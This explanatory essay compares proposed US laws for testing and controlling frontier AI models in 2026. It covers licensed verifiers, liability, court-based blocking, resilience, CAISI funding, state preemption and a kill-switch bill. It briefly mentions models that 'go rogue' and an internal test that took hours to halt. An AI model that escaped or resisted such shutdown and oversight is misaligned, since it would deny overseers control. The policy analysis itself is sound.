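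An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for licensing private verifiers. It says Congress can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". The best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The article argues that licensing verifiers would create a market and attract money and talent to the problem.

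Licensing verifiers would probably produce more testers. It is less clear that it would produce better tests, because a developer choosing between two verifiers may prefer the less demanding one. Public institutes can also develop new tests, as UK AISI has done with its simulated networks. The case for licensing is stronger if verifiers compete to find problems, for example if they earn more for discovering something another verifier missed.

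In September, Schiff suggested a compromise in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), calling for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. A monitor who works at a company every day would notice more than one who visits once a year, but after years among the staff may also come to share their outlook.

### Leaving it to the courts

In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

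Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products. What would count as "reasonable" was unclear. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

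A duty of care spares Congress from writing detailed tests that soon go out of date. American judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless by asking if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In the earlier invented example, a $30 million test cut society's expected loss by $400 million, so a developer that skipped it would clearly be careless.

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm no matter how careful it was. Courts then don't have to decide what a careful developer would have done, which helps when experts disagree. But victims still have to trace the harm to a company that can pay. The SAFE AI bill's liability rule seems aimed at models that act on their own, so it might not help if a criminal used the model in the example to attack a hospital.

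Courts can also act before any harm occurs, but proposals differ on who would have to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the model and the developer would have to sue. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, the government would first have to show in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web.

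Under Anthropic's bill, the model in the example would probably be on sale on Monday, because officials would have little time to prepare a case and the model's ability to find software flaws would not prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The Commerce Department got Fable taken offline with only a letter, but its legal authority for that letter was doubtful, so it is unclear how much power the bill would take away.

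The bill would also let evaluators work without a licence. It offers the fair process that Anthropic asked for in June, but its standard of proof is so high that the government could rarely use it.

| Proposal | Who would test the model? | Could it go on sale on Monday? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No, not without approval | The regulator |
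| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Only after tests, and if it met government standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (December version) | Independent verification organisations | Probably | The government |
| Senate draft | The developer, and perhaps government auditors | Probably | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Yes | A court, at the government's request |
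| No new law | The developer, and CAISI by agreement | Yes | Officials, by informal pressure or export controls |

### Preparing for dangerous models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. For the model in the example, it would mean helping software makers repair flaws faster, getting users to install the updates, and making sure hospitals can treat patients when their computers fail.

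This approach works against any attacker, whichever model they use. It also remains useful if the tests miss a danger, and it doesn't require officials to judge models.

The main weakness of resilience is that it takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organisations change. That should slow down some attackers, but it slows down defenders too. A criminal group can start using a new model in a day, while a hospital may need months to replace old equipment. Resilience is also harder to build against some dangers than others. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but protecting people against a new virus is harder.

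Kapoor and colleagues also want institutional reform, so their argument does not support leaving everything to developers. Project Glasswing was a form of resilience that depended on Anthropic's decision to delay a general release. A country could require such delays and use the time for repairs.

### Do officials know enough?

CAISI has less than a fifth of the budget that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. Stationing evaluators inside every leading company could cost even more. If Congress gave CAISI the job without the money, officials would probably rely on the developers' own results.

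Licensing is also less independent when a company's own employees check the evidence for its licence. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve new aircraft, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

CAISI's budget is $69 million short, a small amount for this industry. Split equally among the six companies that signed the September accord, the shortfall would come to $11.5 million each. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the reviews became much faster as the agency hired more staff. Fees can make an agency too eager to please the companies it regulates, but a fixed charge that doesn't depend on the result reduces that risk.

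Hiring is harder for the government than raising money, because AI companies can pay far more. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The laboratories already employ specialists in nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, but they would still need people who understand the models.

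Private auditors and courts would not remove the need for public expertise. A regulator has to know which auditors are competent, and a judge has to choose between two sides' paid experts. A shortage of that expertise counts most against licensing, because an overworked authority would delay every release. If the authority had only a power to block releases, it would miss some dangerous models but would not delay the others.

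The weakness of the tests affects every option that depends on judging a model, including the current reliance on developers. A licensing authority has the hardest task because it must decide what result is good enough. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June before they wrote the FRONTIER Act, shows how difficult this is. It defines acceptable reduction of catastrophic risk by reference to a model's "anticipated benefits". Weighing benefits is reasonable, but two honest officials could weigh them very differently.

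### Power over companies and speech

Londoño's fear that officials would punish companies they dislike applies most strongly to licensing and powers to block releases. Private auditors have less power, though a government that licenses auditors could still pressure them. Courts are the best protected against this abuse because judges must hear both sides and give reasons.

The risk that officials would abuse a licensing law for political ends has been a weaker argument against legislation since June, because officials managed to apply pressure without such a law. If a statute covered only abilities such as hacking and weapons design, officials would have no lawful ground for blocking a chatbot because they disliked its political answers.

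The right to challenge a block on a model's release in court may help a company less than it seems to. If a model stays on the market for only 10 to 15 months, a developer that wins after six months has already lost 40% to 60% of the model's useful life. A good law would therefore need a very fast appeal, or blocks that expire unless a judge extends them.

### Delay for defenders

In June, OpenAI complained that government review kept the best tools from defenders. That objection applies mainly to licensing and compulsory testing before release, because yearly audits and lawsuits cause little delay and building resilience causes none.

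Reviewers can avoid most of the problem by letting selected defenders use the model during the review. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a limited first release as a way to learn about the harm, but it would also help with this problem. The June order instead makes trusted partners wait for the government's review. In the example, a regulator could let software makers start using the model on Monday and decide about everyone else later.

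Someone would still have to choose the defenders. Large companies are the obvious choice because their repairs protect the most people, but they are also often the developers' customers and business partners. Publishing the selection criteria would let the people running a small hospital or an open-source project ask why they were left out.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American law can stop a foreign company from selling a model in the United States, and could stop American cloud companies from hosting it. But it can't stop people from downloading weights published abroad, or make criminals respect a licence. This objection applies to licensing, testing, audits and lawsuits, but not to resilience.

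Any American rule on release therefore mainly gains time. If defenders had to wait too, a 30-day review would use up about a third of the three-month lead that Raschka found closed models had in early December. If defenders got the closed model at once, the review would not delay them and would keep the model from criminals for an extra month.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare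 to battle over AI regulation*.

Companies that host their own models can largely shut them off already, as Anthropic did with Fable. A shutdown requirement could still help with models running inside a company, where OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping a test after an alarm. Because developers can't shut off downloaded copies, a strict version of the rule might amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most powerful models. That would stop American developers from publishing them but have little effect on Chinese ones.

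### What happens to state laws

A federal law could replace state laws with weaker rules. Congress could include preemption in any of these proposals or leave it out, so this objection doesn't depend on who judges the models.

The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the preemption to three functions. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws.

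Supporters of preemption want to spare companies what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork" (quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). So far, only California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and the three laws are similar. The worry may become more serious if states set their own technical standards, as California's government recommended in November. A developer could then face two tests that require incompatible safeguards.

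In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked for compulsory independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies. The Senate draft would have met only some of these requests, because it would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

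The Senate talks were the most likely route to a law in 2026, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), but by October the negotiators appeared far from a deal. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. But President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a Democratic bill would need many Republican votes. The three bills in Hashim and colleagues' comparison had one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.
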